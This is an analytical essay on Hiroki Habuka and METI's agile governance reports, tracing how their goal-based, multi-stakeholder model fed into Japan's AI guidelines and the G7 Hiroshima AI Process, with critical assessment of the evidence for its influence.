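# Hiroki Habuka and the METI officials behind Japan's agile governance agenda

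## The people, the ministry and the first report, up to 2020

Hiroki Habuka is a Japanese lawyer and a former official of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which is mainly responsible for economic growth and industrial policy. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank where he is a non-resident fellow, credits him as "a lead author" of the ministry's reports on "agile governance", which a METI expert panel issued between 2020 and 2022. Agile governance is a model for regulating digital technology in which governments, companies and citizens keep re-examining risks, goals and rules instead of relying on fixed rules set by the state.

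### Habuka, METI and Society 5.0

Habuka studied law at the University of Tokyo and at Stanford, and was admitted to the bar in Japan in 2012 and in New York in 2019. He worked at the World Trade Organization and at Japan's financial regulator before joining METI on secondment. *Hiroki Habuka*, a profile from Mori Hamada & Matsumoto, a Japanese law firm where he has practised, dates his secondment to 2018. He started as a deputy director in the division that METI's English documents call either the Information Economy Division or the Digital Economy Division, and his title from 2021 was Deputy Director for Global Digital Governance. At the ministry he handled AI, privacy, data security and the regulation of digital platforms, and during that time he also completed online machine-learning courses from Stanford and MIT. He moved to Kyoto University in 2022.

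All of this work started from Society 5.0, the Japanese government's name since 2016 for a human-centred society that joins digital and physical systems to bring growth and solve social problems. The number comes from a Cabinet Office scheme, which METI (2020) repeated in the first report, *Governance Innovation: Redesigning Law and Architecture for Society 5.0*. The scheme counts hunter-gatherer society as 1.0, farming society as 2.0, industrial society as 3.0 and the information society as 4.0. In the information society, people type data into computers and interpret the output, whereas in Society 5.0 sensors collect the data, AI analyses it, and the result goes straight back to a machine in the physical world. This is called a cyber-physical system, and a self-driving car is a typical example.

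Agile governance also depends on the legal distinction between hard and soft law. Hard law is binding, and a court or regulator can punish anyone who breaks it. Soft law consists of guidelines and standards that nobody is legally required to follow, though a ministry or customer may well expect compliance. The 2020 report combines the two, and its enforcement proposals would make little sense without hard law. But the METI panel relied heavily on soft law, and some business readers wrongly concluded that a country had to choose between them. A panel member reported this in September 2021, according to METI's minutes of the study group's 14th meeting (2021).

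### The G20 statement and the study group

In June 2019 Japan hosted the G20's ministers for trade and the digital economy. Under the heading "Governance Innovation", the ministers promised to strive for innovation-friendly policies and to look to remove barriers to innovation. The promise was non-binding, with no deadline and no named measure. According to METI's own account, reproduced in The Living Library's *Governance Innovation ver.2*, the ministry set up its Study Group on New Governance Models in Society 5.0 in light of the statement. METI wrote that Japan itself had proposed the concept at the G20, so the statement is better seen as an international endorsement that Japan obtained for its own project than as an outside source of the idea.

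The group first met on 27 August 2019. It had thirteen members and two observers when the report came out, and its secretariat was made up of METI officials and NTT Data consultants. The report lists these posts for the people who matter most in what follows. The academics' legal fields come from METI's 2021 slides, *GOVERNANCE INNOVATION ver.2*.

| Person | Post | Role in the 2020 report |
|---|---|---|
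| Keita Nishiyama | Director-General, Commerce and Information Policy Bureau, METI | Most senior official in the secretariat |
| Yohei Matsuda | Director, Digital Economy Division, METI | Head of the division in charge |
| Hiroki Habuka | Deputy Director, same division | "Project Lead" |
| Hokuto Osaka | Deputy Director, same division | Secretariat |
| Noriyuki Yanagawa | Professor of economics, University of Tokyo | Chair |
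| Joji (George) Shishido | Professor of constitutional law, University of Tokyo | Vice-chair |
| Tatsuhiko Inatani | Associate professor of criminal law, Kyoto University | Member |
| Masakazu Masujima | Partner, Mori Hamada & Matsumoto | Member |
| Chizuru Suga | Head of the World Economic Forum's Tokyo centre on new technology | Observer |

People moved between the ministry and the panel. Nishiyama had left his post by 27 August 2020, when METI's minutes of the ninth meeting (2020) list him as the former director-general and an official named Hirai as the current one. By November he was back as a panel member. Suga moved from the panel to the ministry, taking over Matsuda's division in July 2021. The other members came from universities, law firms, an auditor and technology companies. No listed member represented a consumer or citizens' group, which is awkward because the agile governance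 model includes communities and individuals among those who govern.

A panel issued the report, but the meeting papers indicate fairly clearly that Habuka's division drafted it, which may be what "lead author" means here. METI's agenda shows that Habuka's division brought an outline to the first meeting. Three weeks later, the division circulated a clean draft, a draft with tracked changes and written comments from Masujima, according to METI's agenda for the second meeting (2019).

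One member then complained that the discussion focused too much on law at the expense of markets, social norms and technical design, and another wanted a careful definition of "trust", according to METI's minutes of the second meeting (2019), which do not name the speakers. In October, members said that the draft left out what would discipline companies, and that only government has the power to take information back if too much of it collects in private hands, according to METI's minutes of the third meeting (2019). These complaints probably had some effect, since the published text has a chapter on governance by businesses and communities and several pages on market discipline.

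METI released a version of the report in December 2019, gathered feedback in Japan and abroad, and published the final English text on 13 July 2020. An OECD director called it the most comprehensive and sophisticated report on the subject so far, according to the ministry's own slides.

So "lead author" most plausibly means that Habuka ran the drafting, not that he originated every idea in the text. Yanagawa and Shishido signed their prefaces, but no other part carries an individual's name. Shishido called the main body "strictly a summary of a discussion by an internal committee of the government". Some passages do suggest particular contributors. For example, the proposals on criminal liability may have come from Inatani, because they fall in his field and he presented to the panel on the design of liability rules in August 2020.

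### Why fixed rules fail

The study group gave "governance innovation" three senses. *Governance for innovation* means rules that encourage new technology. *Governance of innovation* means control of the risks that technology brings to safety, privacy, democracy or fair competition. *Governance by innovation* means using new technology as a tool of control. The group admitted that the first two conflict, since removing rules leaves new risks unchecked and adding rules slows innovation. Much therefore depends on the third. If a sensor detects a fault sooner than an annual inspection would, a regulator can drop the inspection and still have a safer plant.

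The panel criticized the ordinary way of regulating business in Japan. A statute defines a type of business and lists what firms must do. Officials check compliance at intervals, often once a year. A ministry or court then punishes whoever broke a rule on purpose or through negligence. METI counted more than 240 laws of this kind. The panel thought the method had worked well enough where technology changed slowly, people collected the data and made the decisions, and business stayed inside national borders. It argued that Society 5.0 removes all of these conditions and so damages every stage of regulation.

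Writing rules is difficult because lawmakers cannot list the right conduct for technology they have not seen. A law that sets detailed duties tends to lock in whatever method was common when it passed. Machine learning makes this worse because a system whose parameters change with new data may no longer behave as it did in testing.

Monitoring is harder because inspectors cannot usefully examine a million lines of code the way they can a boiler. The panel cited Volkswagen, whose software lowered emissions during tests and went undetected for about six years.

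Enforcement based on negligence presupposes that somebody could have foreseen the harm. Pricing algorithms that companies design independently can settle on prices above the competitive level without any designer intending it. Punishing one designer would teach the others little about what to do differently, and the fear of punishment gives everyone a reason to hide the fault.

The panel based this thinking on the American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig's claim that four things regulate behaviour: law, social norms, markets and "architecture", the physical or technical design of the place where people act. While a law forbids an act and threatens a penalty, software can make the act impossible, and the user may never notice. Companies write that software, so they already make many of the rules people live under. Yanagawa noted in his preface that regulators have long known less than the firms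 they oversee, in banking for example. In his view, the newer difficulty is that somebody has to translate statutes from ordinary language into program code, and at present only the companies can do it.

The diagnosis is persuasive on monitoring and liability, but the Volkswagen case fits the proposed remedy less well. Volkswagen broke a clear rule by giving regulators false information, and a model that relies more on companies' own explanations is more exposed to such fraud unless someone independent checks them. The panel warned that self-governing businesses face conflicts of interest, and it included audits and disclosure duties for that reason.

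### What the panel proposed

The central proposal for rule-making was to move from rules that prescribe conduct to laws that set a goal, such as safety or privacy, and let companies choose how to meet it. Companies, users, engineers and lawyers would together write non-binding guidelines to fill in the detail. The government would review the laws and guidelines often, using data from monitoring and disputes. It would also make more use of the regulatory sandbox, a scheme begun in 2018 that lets firms test new technology with limited participants for a limited time. Thirteen projects had been approved by the end of November 2019.

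For monitoring, the panel proposed that companies "comply *and* explain". This adapted the "comply or explain" rule in corporate governance codes, which ask companies to follow a principle or say why they haven't. The panel wanted an explanation in every case because a bare statement that a firm meets a goal doesn't show how. Each company would describe how its system reaches the goal and how it detects and controls risks. The degree of checking would rise with the stakes, from a self-check through peer review to an external audit. Where possible, companies, regulators and users would monitor real-time data instead of waiting for periodic reports. The panel rejected making companies hand over their source code, arguing that regulators would struggle to judge it and that disclosure could endanger trade secrets and basic rights.

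Readers who think of agile governance as purely voluntary tend to miss the panel's proposals on enforcement. The panel wanted penalties large enough to matter, scaled to the social impact of the violation. The government could also publish violations and let investors and customers react. After a serious accident involving AI, an expert committee would look for the cause. A company that had taken precautions, reported the accident, cooperated and promised improvements could avoid criminal sanctions through a deferred prosecution agreement, an idea the panel borrowed from the United States. Insurance would help compensate victims when nobody was clearly at fault.

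Deferred prosecution works only if the company could otherwise be prosecuted, since that threat is why it opens its records. The 2020 model therefore depends on hard law, and Shishido wrote in his preface that the aim was not merely to ease regulation.

METI's "Super Certified Operators" scheme for industrial safety shows how the parts fit together. Under the High Pressure Gas Safety Act, an ordinary plant operator has to shut down every year for a safety inspection. The scheme lets a plant run for up to eight years without stopping if the operator uses technology such as connected sensors and has its own risk management system. The operator must still carry out inspections, but no longer has to shut down every year. The example illustrates the approach well but is rather weak evidence for it, because the report contains no accident figures for the two groups of plants and a gas plant is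 far more predictable than a learning algorithm. The state also still decides who qualifies, so the scheme is some way from companies governing themselves.

### Do companies know what a goal requires?

The panel itself pointed out that if a statute says only "ensure safety", a company may not know what it has to do. Officials gain wide discretion, and firms cannot tell which conduct is forbidden. Firms without expert staff struggle to justify their choices. Some companies will do too much to comply, and others too little.

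The report proposed guidelines as a layer between the law and the code. A small firm that cannot afford its own compliance research can follow the guidelines and be reasonably confident that it meets the law's goal. A firm with a better method can use that instead and explain it. The government would convene the discussion and, where trust requires it, certify that a firm meets the standard. Japan had some experience with this arrangement from its safety rules for electrical appliances, which once fixed the size, shape and materials of products. The revised rules state only the performance that safety requires, and industrial standards describe one accepted way to achieve it.

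This works for toasters because the standards are stable and detailed. Software changes quickly, and the panel conceded that guidelines would not fundamentally solve the problem of keeping up with it. It also warned that guidelines would hinder innovation if officials enforced them as if they were law. Reassuring companies without hindering innovation is hard, because the more reliably a guideline keeps the companies that follow it out of trouble, the riskier it becomes to do anything else.

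The panel continued its discussions after the first report, and by September 2021 it had named its model "agile governance" and illustrated it with a two-loop diagram. That month Suga, newly in charge of the division, told the METI panel that the approach could mass-produce guidelines that could not be enforced. A member responded that hard law should provide certification and sanctions. In January 2022 another member was still asking for clarity about what a company must do to earn a good assessment, and suggested that the guidance itself should be agile, according to METI's minutes of the 16th meeting (2022).

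## The agile governance model and its presentation abroad, 2021–2022

The METI study group's first report dealt mostly with how a country writes, monitors and enforces rules. Its second, *Governance Innovation Ver. 2: A Guide to Designing and Implementing Agile Governance*, set out a routine that any organisation could follow, whether a ministry, a company or a town. METI published it as a draft in February 2021 and in final form that July (METI, 2021).

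The group defined governance as the design and operation of technical, organisational and social systems by stakeholders, who aim to keep risks at an acceptable level while getting as much benefit as possible from innovation. Stakeholders are all those with an interest in the outcome, so companies and residents govern as well as the state. An acceptable risk may be well above the lowest possible one. In METI's slides on the report, "acceptable" means acceptable to stakeholders, but the definition doesn't settle whose view counts when stakeholders disagree, as the company that earns money from a delivery drone and the pedestrian underneath it might.

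The group wanted governance to be "agile" largely because it thought goals change with technology. Privacy, for example, once meant that nobody watched your private life, and now it also means that companies handle your data properly. In the third report, *Agile Governance Update* (2022), METI wrote that constitutional values change slowly, through long public deliberation, while quick revisions happen in the running of a particular service, such as drone delivery. METI also expected values that people work out in one field to reach the constitutional level more often than they do now.

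### The two loops

The routine has six steps.

1. Analyse conditions and risks. The organisation looks at the technology, the market, the law and the harm that its system might do.
2. Set goals, and balance the ones that conflict. A service that analyses more personal data may work better but expose its users more.
3. Design the system. This covers the software and machines, and also the staff, internal rules and contracts around them.
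4. Run the system, monitor it (with real-time data where possible) and tell the people it may affect how it is doing.
5. Evaluate whether the system has met its goals. If it hasn't, go back to step 3.
6. Analyse the conditions and risks again. If they have changed, decide whether the goals should change too, and then redesign the system.

Steps 3 to 5 form the inner loop, which is roughly the "plan, do, check, act" routine of ordinary business management. The outer loop returns to conditions, risks and goals, because a company can carry out the inner loop without mistakes and still pursue a goal that no longer makes sense. In a talk transcribed in a Taiwanese online archive, Habuka explained that the inner loop is not enough where the environment, the risks and the goals keep changing.

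METI did not say how often an organisation should repeat the agile governance cycle. In February 2022, Teruka Sumiya of the World Economic Forum gave a list of unsolved problems to one of the Japan Deep Learning Association's (JDLA) study groups on AI policy. The list included how to keep track of changing risks and who decides the criteria for evaluation, according to JDLA's *Study Group ‘AI governance and its Evaluation’ Report on the Session #6* (2022).

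### A gas plant as an illustration

A scheme dating from 2017 lets certified high-pressure gas plants run for up to eight years without a shutdown. METI presented it as a case of technology improving regulation and did not apply the two loops to it. The illustration that follows therefore uses invented faults and events.

The operator starts with what can go wrong, such as corrosion that ends in a leak, and with what sensors can detect. It sets the goal that a leak should be no more likely than it was under yearly shutdowns. It then designs a system with sensors on the pipes and valves, a rule about which reading stops the plant, and a shift manager with the authority to stop it. While the plant runs, the operator records the readings and reports them to the regulator. A year later, an inspection finds thin metal in one type of valve, which the sensors had missed. The goal was fine but the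 system fell short of it, so the operator completes the inner loop by adding sensors or checking those valves by hand.

Now suppose the sensors miss nothing, but a developer builds two hundred homes beside the fence. Every reading still meets the target, so an operator who ran only the inner loop would find nothing to fix. In the outer loop, the operator reassesses the risks. A chance of a leak that was tolerable beside an empty field may be too high beside homes, so the operator sets a stricter goal and redesigns the system to meet it.

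The regulator can apply both loops to the law itself. It would use accident figures from certified plants to check whether the scheme achieves its aim, and it might need a different aim if a new threat emerged, such as attacks on connected sensors. Habuka recommended testing laws in general this way in *Governance for Society 5.0*, a Governance Matters interview he gave while at the ministry.

The real scheme may have had few users. At the February 2022 session, someone said that one or two companies had obtained "smart plant" certification, apparently under this scheme. The explanation given was that companies dislike new things and prefer to do the minimum. JDLA's summary doesn't name the speaker or give a source for the figure. If the figure is roughly right, hardly any companies had used the scheme in more than four years, even though it let them skip costly shutdowns.

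### Who does what

In METI's diagram, an arrow labelled "Transparency & Accountability" leads out of the loop at the point where the system runs. The organisation should disclose its goals, its design, the remaining risks, the results and its remedies for people it harms. Habuka called this "the key" to the model. Companies, officials and citizens share the checking that an inspector does for everyone in the older arrangement, and each can judge the others only on what they disclose.

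The group had already asked companies to "comply and explain", and in the 2022 Update METI gave some evidence for requiring both. It cited a survey on the older "comply or explain" rule, in which half of the responding companies leaned towards complying as far as possible to avoid having to explain, and 28 per cent said that they complied only formally. METI also pointed to IBM, which in 2019 released a million facial images taken from the photo site Flickr. IBM relied on the photographers' open licences, but some users objected that they had never agreed to this use. METI concluded that a legal basis is not enough without a proper explanation to the people affected.

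Under this model, government no longer writes the rules alone. It brings the parties together to write them and designs incentives for companies to take part. Companies move from following rules to making them, since they know the technology best. Citizens contribute their values and judgements outside elections too. METI's example of this was Kakogawa, the first Japanese city to adopt Decidim, an online platform that collects residents' views and feeds them into policy.

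Someone must still decide which tasks to leave to the law and which to companies or the market. The group called this "governance of governance" and suggested that specialised public agencies do it. Typically, the law sets the level of the goals, companies choose the methods, and customers and communities continually assess the results. METI did not offer the model as a replacement for all conventional regulation, because it accepted that detailed state rules may suit extremely dangerous things such as nuclear power plants.

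The role the model gives citizens is its least convincing part. Habuka told Governance Matters that individuals and communities would no longer be "vulnerable actors who lack sufficient information". This is better read as a hope than as a description, because METI itself wrote in the Update that public comments had had too little effect on the administration and that ordinary people have limited influence over companies.

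### From the model to AI policy

The agile governance model entered AI policy through another METI panel, led by Toshiya Watanabe of the University of Tokyo. The panel's members included the heads of two consumer organisations. Its report, *AI Governance in Japan Ver. 1.1*, issued on 9 July 2021, adapted the study group's definition of governance to AI. In February 2021, Habuka and Hirofumi Sugano, a colleague in his METI division, had presented drafts of this report and the study group's at a single JDLA session.

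Watanabe's panel reasoned that Japan already had goals for AI in government principles from 2019, which covered matters such as privacy, fairness and security. Companies struggled to turn these principles into daily practice, and one industry group that had tried concluded that it needed something between the two. The panel recommended non-binding guidelines for this middle level because binding rules could hold back innovation. It considered legally binding requirements for AI in general "unnecessary at the moment". The European Commission, by contrast, had proposed an AI law in April 2021 with checks before sale, market surveillance and penalties.

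The panel based this conclusion on industry opinion and on efforts to educate consumers, including a government handbook on using AI. Neither supports it very strongly. The panel had drawn heavily on companies' comments to the European Commission, many of which accepted binding rules for high-risk AI in principle, provided that their scope was carefully defined. Rules on remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, by their faces for example) were fairly popular, but nobody favoured a law covering every use of AI. The panel also wrote that better consumer literacy could not solve the problem alone, because it depends on companies giving out proper information. In a 2017 survey it cited, the most common answer about robots and AI was that the respondent had no specific image of them yet.

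The panel's better argument was that the same technology has different effects depending on where it is used. People can easily notice and refuse facial recognition that unlocks a phone, but cameras that follow crowds through a city are hard to notice or refuse. Cars and medical equipment already had strict safety regimes, and the panel preferred to let those sectors adapt their own rules. This approach works where a sector has a capable regulator, but it offers less to people harmed by AI systems in sectors without one.

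The guidelines came out on the same day as METI's *Governance Guidelines for Implementation of AI Principles* (2021) and follow the loops closely. A company first considers the possible harm, how far the public accepts the technology and its own experience with AI. It may decide not to build the system. If it goes ahead, it considers setting goals, looks for gaps between the goals and its current practice, and builds a management system to close them. People independent of the system's design and operation then evaluate it, and the company reviews the risks again. In the revised version of January 2022, METI stressed that the guidelines are not legally binding and following them does not prove compliance with the law.

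A company that expects only minor harm may choose not to set goals or disclose its governance information, as long as it is ready to explain why. This is closer to the old "comply or explain" approach than to what the study group had asked for.

Watanabe's panel saw that companies might have little reason to use such guidelines. It mentioned extra points in government procurement as a possible reward and a survey to find out whether anyone was using the guidelines. It left enforcement for later discussion.

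### What the 2022 Update added

METI wrote the Update partly because readers of the earlier reports kept asking how to put the model into practice. The draft is dated 31 January 2022, and the final version appeared in August. Much of the new material concerns incentives.

METI argued that under the existing system, which punishes a company only for breaking a specific duty, the company's safest course is to comply formally and do nothing more, even when it knows of a risk the rules don't cover. METI therefore suggested strict liability for accidents involving highly uncertain technology, so that a company is liable for the harm even if nobody proves it was careless. The company would then have to weigh the risks itself. But strict liability alone might discourage companies from introducing new products, so METI combined it with the deferred prosecution idea from the first report.

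If a foreseeable risk caused an accident, the company would provide information and compensate the victims. If nobody could have foreseen the risk, prosecutors would hold off as long as the company cooperated and promised improvements. A company that refused to cooperate or broke its promises would face substantial fines and could lose its certification. Insurance and public compensation would protect victims. The outcome would depend heavily on who decides what was foreseeable, since a company that had never looked for a risk might claim that nobody could have foreseen it.

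METI proposed a shared store of data on accidents and near misses, which insurers or a certification body could run. It also drew on a law, in force since 2021, that requires Japan's largest digital platforms to disclose their trading terms and send the minister an assessment of their own conduct. The minister reviews the assessment, consults business partners, consumers and academics, and publishes an evaluation.

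### Companies that mark their own work

A company that follows the model picks many of its own goals, designs its own controls and judges whether they worked. This gives it a reason to pick goals it already meets. Participants in the February 2022 JDLA session discussed a version of this problem, that an innovative company can write rules that suit itself. Noriyuki Yanagawa, the study group's chair, warned there that a law based on a single company's rules or information could lead to a monopoly.

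METI argues that disclosure lets customers, investors and communities see a company's goals and complain if they are too easy. This helps, but the company writes the disclosure itself. When Habuka presented the draft of the second report in February 2021, the discussion turned to cover-ups of fraud by someone at the centre of a company. The answer was that sanctions and whistleblower protection should make hiding fraud riskier than disclosing it, according to JDLA's *Study Group ‘AI governance and its Evaluation’ Report on the Session #9* (2021).

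Liability is the stronger reply because it works even if a company is dishonest about its goals. A company that set a weak safety target would still have to pay if someone got hurt. Habuka added in his interview that penalties should depend on how well the company governed itself before the accident and how much it cooperated afterwards, which would give it a reason to set serious goals.

For AI, though, these were still proposals. Watanabe's panel repeated the study group's warning that existing law could leave victims without a remedy if nobody could tell whose negligence had caused the damage, or if the provider had no money. AI companies also faced no equivalent of the minister's review of digital platforms. Under the guidelines, a company's independent evaluators could be its own employees, and asking outsiders for their opinion was only something to "consider". The objection is therefore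 stronger against Japan's AI policy of 2022 than against the model on paper, which was backed by hard law.

### Presenting the model abroad

*GOVERNANCE INNOVATION 報告書の概要* (2022), METI's overview of the series, records that the ministry published all three reports in English as well as Japanese. Habuka did much of the explaining. In his interview, he asked readers to imagine two delivery drones that collide and injure a pedestrian although neither has a faulty algorithm, and asked whether punishing someone would make society better. In the talk in the Taiwanese archive, he contrasted a "vertical" model, in which government makes the rules and everybody else obeys, with a "horizontal" one that companies, citizens and officials share.

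The World Economic Forum, which organises the Davos meetings, had used the name "agile governance" before METI, in a white paper of 2018, as METI acknowledged in its slides of April 2021. METI claimed that its own report showed how to carry out the idea and that the Forum had not. The two had also set up the Forum's Tokyo centre in 2018, together with a Japanese think tank. In 2020 a council of the Forum helped to choose Habuka as one of the fifty most influential people "revolutionising government", so the honour came partly from an organisation that already worked with METI.

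Japan joined six other governments in the Agile Nations network in 2020, and the OECD adopted a recommendation on agile regulation in October 2021. Habuka also briefed the study group on an OECD guidebook on innovative governance, according to Mizuho Research & Technologies' *令和３年度産業経済研究委託事業（アジャイル・ガバナンスの実践事例調査）調査報告書* (2022), a contractor's report for METI. This shows that METI's officials were taking part in an international discussion, but not that they led it, because several governments and the Forum were pursuing similar ideas at the same time.

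METI made a bolder case in its slides. It quoted a deputy head of the Danish Business Authority, who wrote that finding good inspiration sometimes means going "to the other side of the world", and the chair of a Swedish government committee on technology and ethics, who called the report "great input". The quotations appear next to figures on who had viewed a LinkedIn post, and some may well be comments on it. METI chose them, so they don't show how many people were unimpressed. Praise is also easy to give, and neither official named a rule or decision that the report had changed. One of the other people who praised the report had previously worked on agile governance at the Forum.

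A foreign government's use of the framework in its own work would be much better evidence. METI claimed one such case in the slides, saying that Britain had written a document analysing its own regulations with the first report's framework. METI did not give the document's title or say whether any British regulation changed as a result.

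## Habuka explains Japan to the G7, 2023–2024

After leaving METI in 2022, Habuka explained Japan's policy from outside the government. But that December he sat on the study group whose reports he had helped to write, according to METI's minutes of the group's 18th meeting (2022). The minutes list him as a professor at Kyoto University's law school and chief executive of the company Smart Governance. By February 2023 he was also a fellow at CSIS. He later became representative director of the AI Governance Association, a group of companies that CSIS describes as the largest in Japan dedicated to the subject.

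These posts matter for judging what Habuka wrote about business-led governance. He knows the subject from inside both a ministry and a company, but a policy that leaves most decisions to companies also suits the members of an association he leads. His CSIS profile lists these posts, but the author notes on his 2023 papers mention only the fellowship. A reader of the first paper would not learn from it that Habuka had been a lead author of the METI reports he presented as the basis of Japan's policy.

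### Regulation "on" AI and regulation "for" AI

CSIS published that first paper, *Japan's Approach to AI Regulation and Its Impact on the 2023 G7 Presidency*, on 14 February 2023, the year Japan chaired the G7 group of large democracies. Habuka divided Japan's rules into regulation "on" AI, which manages its risks, and regulation "for" AI, which changes older laws that stop people from using it. He counted guidelines and standards as regulation too.

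Japan had no general law restricting AI, and no sector-specific law banned it outright, though some imposed duties. Firms that traded shares at high speed by algorithm had to register, manage their risks and keep transaction records. Large online malls and app stores had to disclose the main factors behind their search rankings. The competition authority had studied whether algorithms could lead to cartels and concluded that existing law covered most of the problem.

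Japan had also changed its rules to allow more uses of AI. Since 2020 the law had allowed cars to drive themselves under certain conditions, and Honda sold the first approved model in 2021. Credit card companies once had to set each customer's limit with a statutory formula based on income, family structure and other factors, but certified companies could now use data and AI instead. Habuka also wrote that copying material to train AI did not infringe copyright. He qualified this in his slides for a January 2024 talk, *Japan’s Approach to AI Regulation* (2024), adding that the exemption does not apply if the copying unfairly harms the copyright holder and that it covers only training, not what the model later produces.

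The largest project was a review by the Digital Rincho, a temporary commission that the cabinet set up in November 2021. It was to examine about 5,000 rules that relied on people or paper, such as requirements for on-site inspections, written documents or full-time staff at a site. In the January 2024 talk, Habuka put the number at about 10,000. For instance, a rule that a person must inspect a bridge by eye prevents the use of a camera with image recognition, even if the camera finds more cracks.

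Habuka acknowledged that nobody had yet settled what kind of AI would satisfy the revised rules. This is a bigger problem than his brief mention suggests, because once a camera may replace an inspector, someone has to decide how many cracks it may miss, and that decision is regulation "on" AI. Separating regulation "on" AI from regulation "for" AI is a useful way to sort Japan's laws, but a government can't finish revising its rules "for" AI without also writing rules "on" it.

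In the 2024 slides he gave three reasons for Japan's approach: a severe labour shortage, a culture friendly to AI and "no strong reason to regulate AI". The shortage is a good reason to want AI. The third reason comes close to assuming the conclusion, and a later slide lists bias, threats to democracy, harmful uses and the difficulty of predicting what AI will do.

### Two groups of countries and three steps

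Habuka sorted the G7 countries into two groups. France, Germany, Italy and Canada favoured general hard law with significant penalties. The EU's AI Act would bind the first three, and Canada had proposed its own law. Japan and Britain favoured a sector-specific approach and soft law. He placed the United States in this second group for the time being, because a bill in Congress could have moved it to the first.

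He then argued that the two groups' draft laws and guidelines had much in common, apart from whether they were binding. Both pursued goals from the OECD's 2019 AI principles, such as fairness, safety and transparency. Both recommended or required impact assessments, records and information for the people affected, at least for some high-risk systems. Even the hard-law countries had left the details open. A law may require a company to explain its algorithm, but someone still has to work out how to do so in plain language, and companies in Tokyo and Paris face the same difficulty.

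Habuka therefore proposed cooperation in three steps. Countries would first share cases of AI causing harm and of methods that had worked, so they could base rules on actual problems. They would then turn the best methods into international standards. The third and most ambitious step was interoperability, in which countries would accept each other's security certificates and impact assessments. He thought it was too early to discuss how that would work, since most of the laws did not yet exist.

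### What the G7 adopted

The G7's digital ministers met in Takasaki on 29 and 30 April 2023. In their declaration (G7, 2023), they stressed interoperability between AI governance frameworks and accepted that members' policy instruments would differ. They attached the G7's *Action Plan for promoting global interoperability between tools for trustworthy AI*. The leaders took a similar position at their Hiroshima summit in May. They said that work on standards would respect legally binding frameworks, according to IAPP's *G7 commits devising global AI standards*, so the countries that favored binding law made no concession.

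The leaders also started the Hiroshima AI Process to deal with generative AI, systems such as ChatGPT that produce text or images. The ministers discussed it online with the OECD on 7 September, according to the G7 statement of that date. In their statement of 30 October, the G7 leaders told the ministers to complete a policy framework by the end of the year, and the ministers endorsed one on 1 December. It has four parts: an OECD report on risks and opportunities, twelve guiding principles, a code of conduct for developers, and joint projects on matters such as labelling AI-made content. Under the voluntary code, a developer should test a system before and after release, report what it can and can't do, protect it from intruders, and share information about incidents.

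The Government of Japan's *Hiroshima AI Process* (2024) presents the framework as the world's first international effort to promote safe, secure and trustworthy AI. That overstates its novelty, because the G7 ministers had built on the OECD's principles for trustworthy AI.

| Habuka's step, February 2023 | Ministers' action plan, April 2023 | Code of conduct, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries share incidents and good practice | A workshop for experts on tools, opportunities and obstacles | Developers share information on risks and incidents with one another, governments and the public |
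| Common standards | Raise awareness of standards, help people take part in writing them and encourage their use | Developers help to write and use standards |
| One country accepts another's certificates or assessments | Discussion of interoperability, including "potential certification schemes" | No certification scheme |

The code matches Habuka's proposals well on standards but only partly on sharing, where it relies on companies and he had written mainly about governments. On the last step, the ministers adopted the term "interoperability" and agreed to discuss it.

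In June 2023, Habuka wrote in CSIS's *The Path to Trustworthy AI* that it was not entirely clear what G7 cooperation would add to existing national policies and international projects. He pointed out that a technical standard can measure how well a system classifies images but can't settle what counts as fair. The G7 ministers had also not said how standards relate to each country's law, so a company could meet an international standard and still face conflicting national rules.

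### How much of this came from Habuka?

The resemblance on AI is weak evidence that Habuka influenced the G7. Standards bodies, the OECD and a joint EU–US council were already working on his first two steps, as he wrote in February. His paper did not discuss generative AI, which became the subject of the Hiroshima AI Process. METI was also only one of three hosts at Takasaki, alongside the Digital Agency and the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, according to the latter's *Results of the G7 Digital and Tech Ministers’ Meeting in Takasaki, Gunma* (2023).

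The origins of another part of the declaration, on emerging technologies, are easier to trace. METI wanted the G7 to endorse agile governance, and in December 2022 a METI official explained the plan to the study group. A taskforce of experts from G7 countries would make the proposal, because a proposal from outside government would have more legitimacy, and the ministers would then agree to it. Habuka and World Economic Forum staff had written a draft for the taskforce to start from. He told the study group that the draft condensed its discussions of the past three years.

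Some members had doubts about the draft and about the group's own next report. One warned that rules that change too often can surprise people. Another asked how a process could consult everyone and still be quick, and was told there was a trade-off. Someone also asked what would happen if a powerful participant dominated the consultation. The reply was that the text did not yet deal with this properly.

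The taskforce's final principles, which Backer (2023) reprints, keep much of the study group's thinking, including on hard law. The taskforce called for effective sanctions and suggested strict liability and deferred prosecution as options. It also wanted people to have a right to legal remedies if a company excludes them from decisions about a system that significantly affects them.

In the declaration, the ministers acknowledged the need for "agile, more distributed and multi-stakeholder governance and legal frameworks" and for "a possible common approach" based on the taskforce's input. They mentioned neither sanctions nor liability there. In *Five Years of the Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution Japan* (2023), the World Economic Forum's Tokyo centre counted the passage among its achievements.

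Habuka probably helped put agile governance into a G7 text, but the text contains no commitments. The endorsement is also less independent than it looks, because Habuka, a former METI official, and the ministry's partner organisation had written the first draft of the experts' advice. In his June commentary, Habuka described the taskforce as a group of leading academics and practitioners and said that its framework would offer "an important perspective", but he did not mention his own part in it.

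### Comparing the code with national rules

In May 2024 Habuka wrote about the code of conduct again in CSIS's *Shaping Global AI Governance*, with David Socol de la Osa, an assistant professor at Hitotsubashi University. Microsoft funded this paper, while the February 2023 paper had no outside sponsor. The 2024 paper recommends making countries' rules consistent, which would save money for a company that sells AI worldwide. But several of its other recommendations would create more work for companies like Microsoft.

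The paper covered Canada, the EU, Japan, Britain and the United States. For each, it described the state of regulation, identified the documents closest to the G7 code in structure and function, and compared their contents with the code. It found a large overlap. Canada had a voluntary code for generative AI. Britain had published a guide to safety practices for the most advanced models, which the paper described as highly compatible with the G7 code. American companies had made voluntary commitments to the White House, and a federal agency had issued a framework for managing AI risks. Japan's new AI Guidelines for Business included the G7 principles directly. The EU's AI Act required codes of practice, which had not yet been written and could draw on the G7 code.

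The journal version, *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* (Habuka and Socol de la Osa, 2025), says its analysis demonstrated "a high degree of interoperability". This overstates the evidence, which shows only that the documents cover the same subjects. In February 2023 Habuka had used "interoperability" for an arrangement in which one country's certificate is accepted in another, and the comparison found no such arrangement. Most of the close matches were themselves voluntary, and Japan's guidelines matched because their drafters had built the G7 principles into them.

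There is some evidence that the code affected binding law. CSIS's *Advancing the Hiroshima AI Process Code of Conduct* reports that members of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act said the code had directly inspired some sections, and it gives an article on transparency as an example. The code may well have shaped the wording, but it can't be the origin of the EU's transparency duties, because the European Commission's 2021 draft already contained some.

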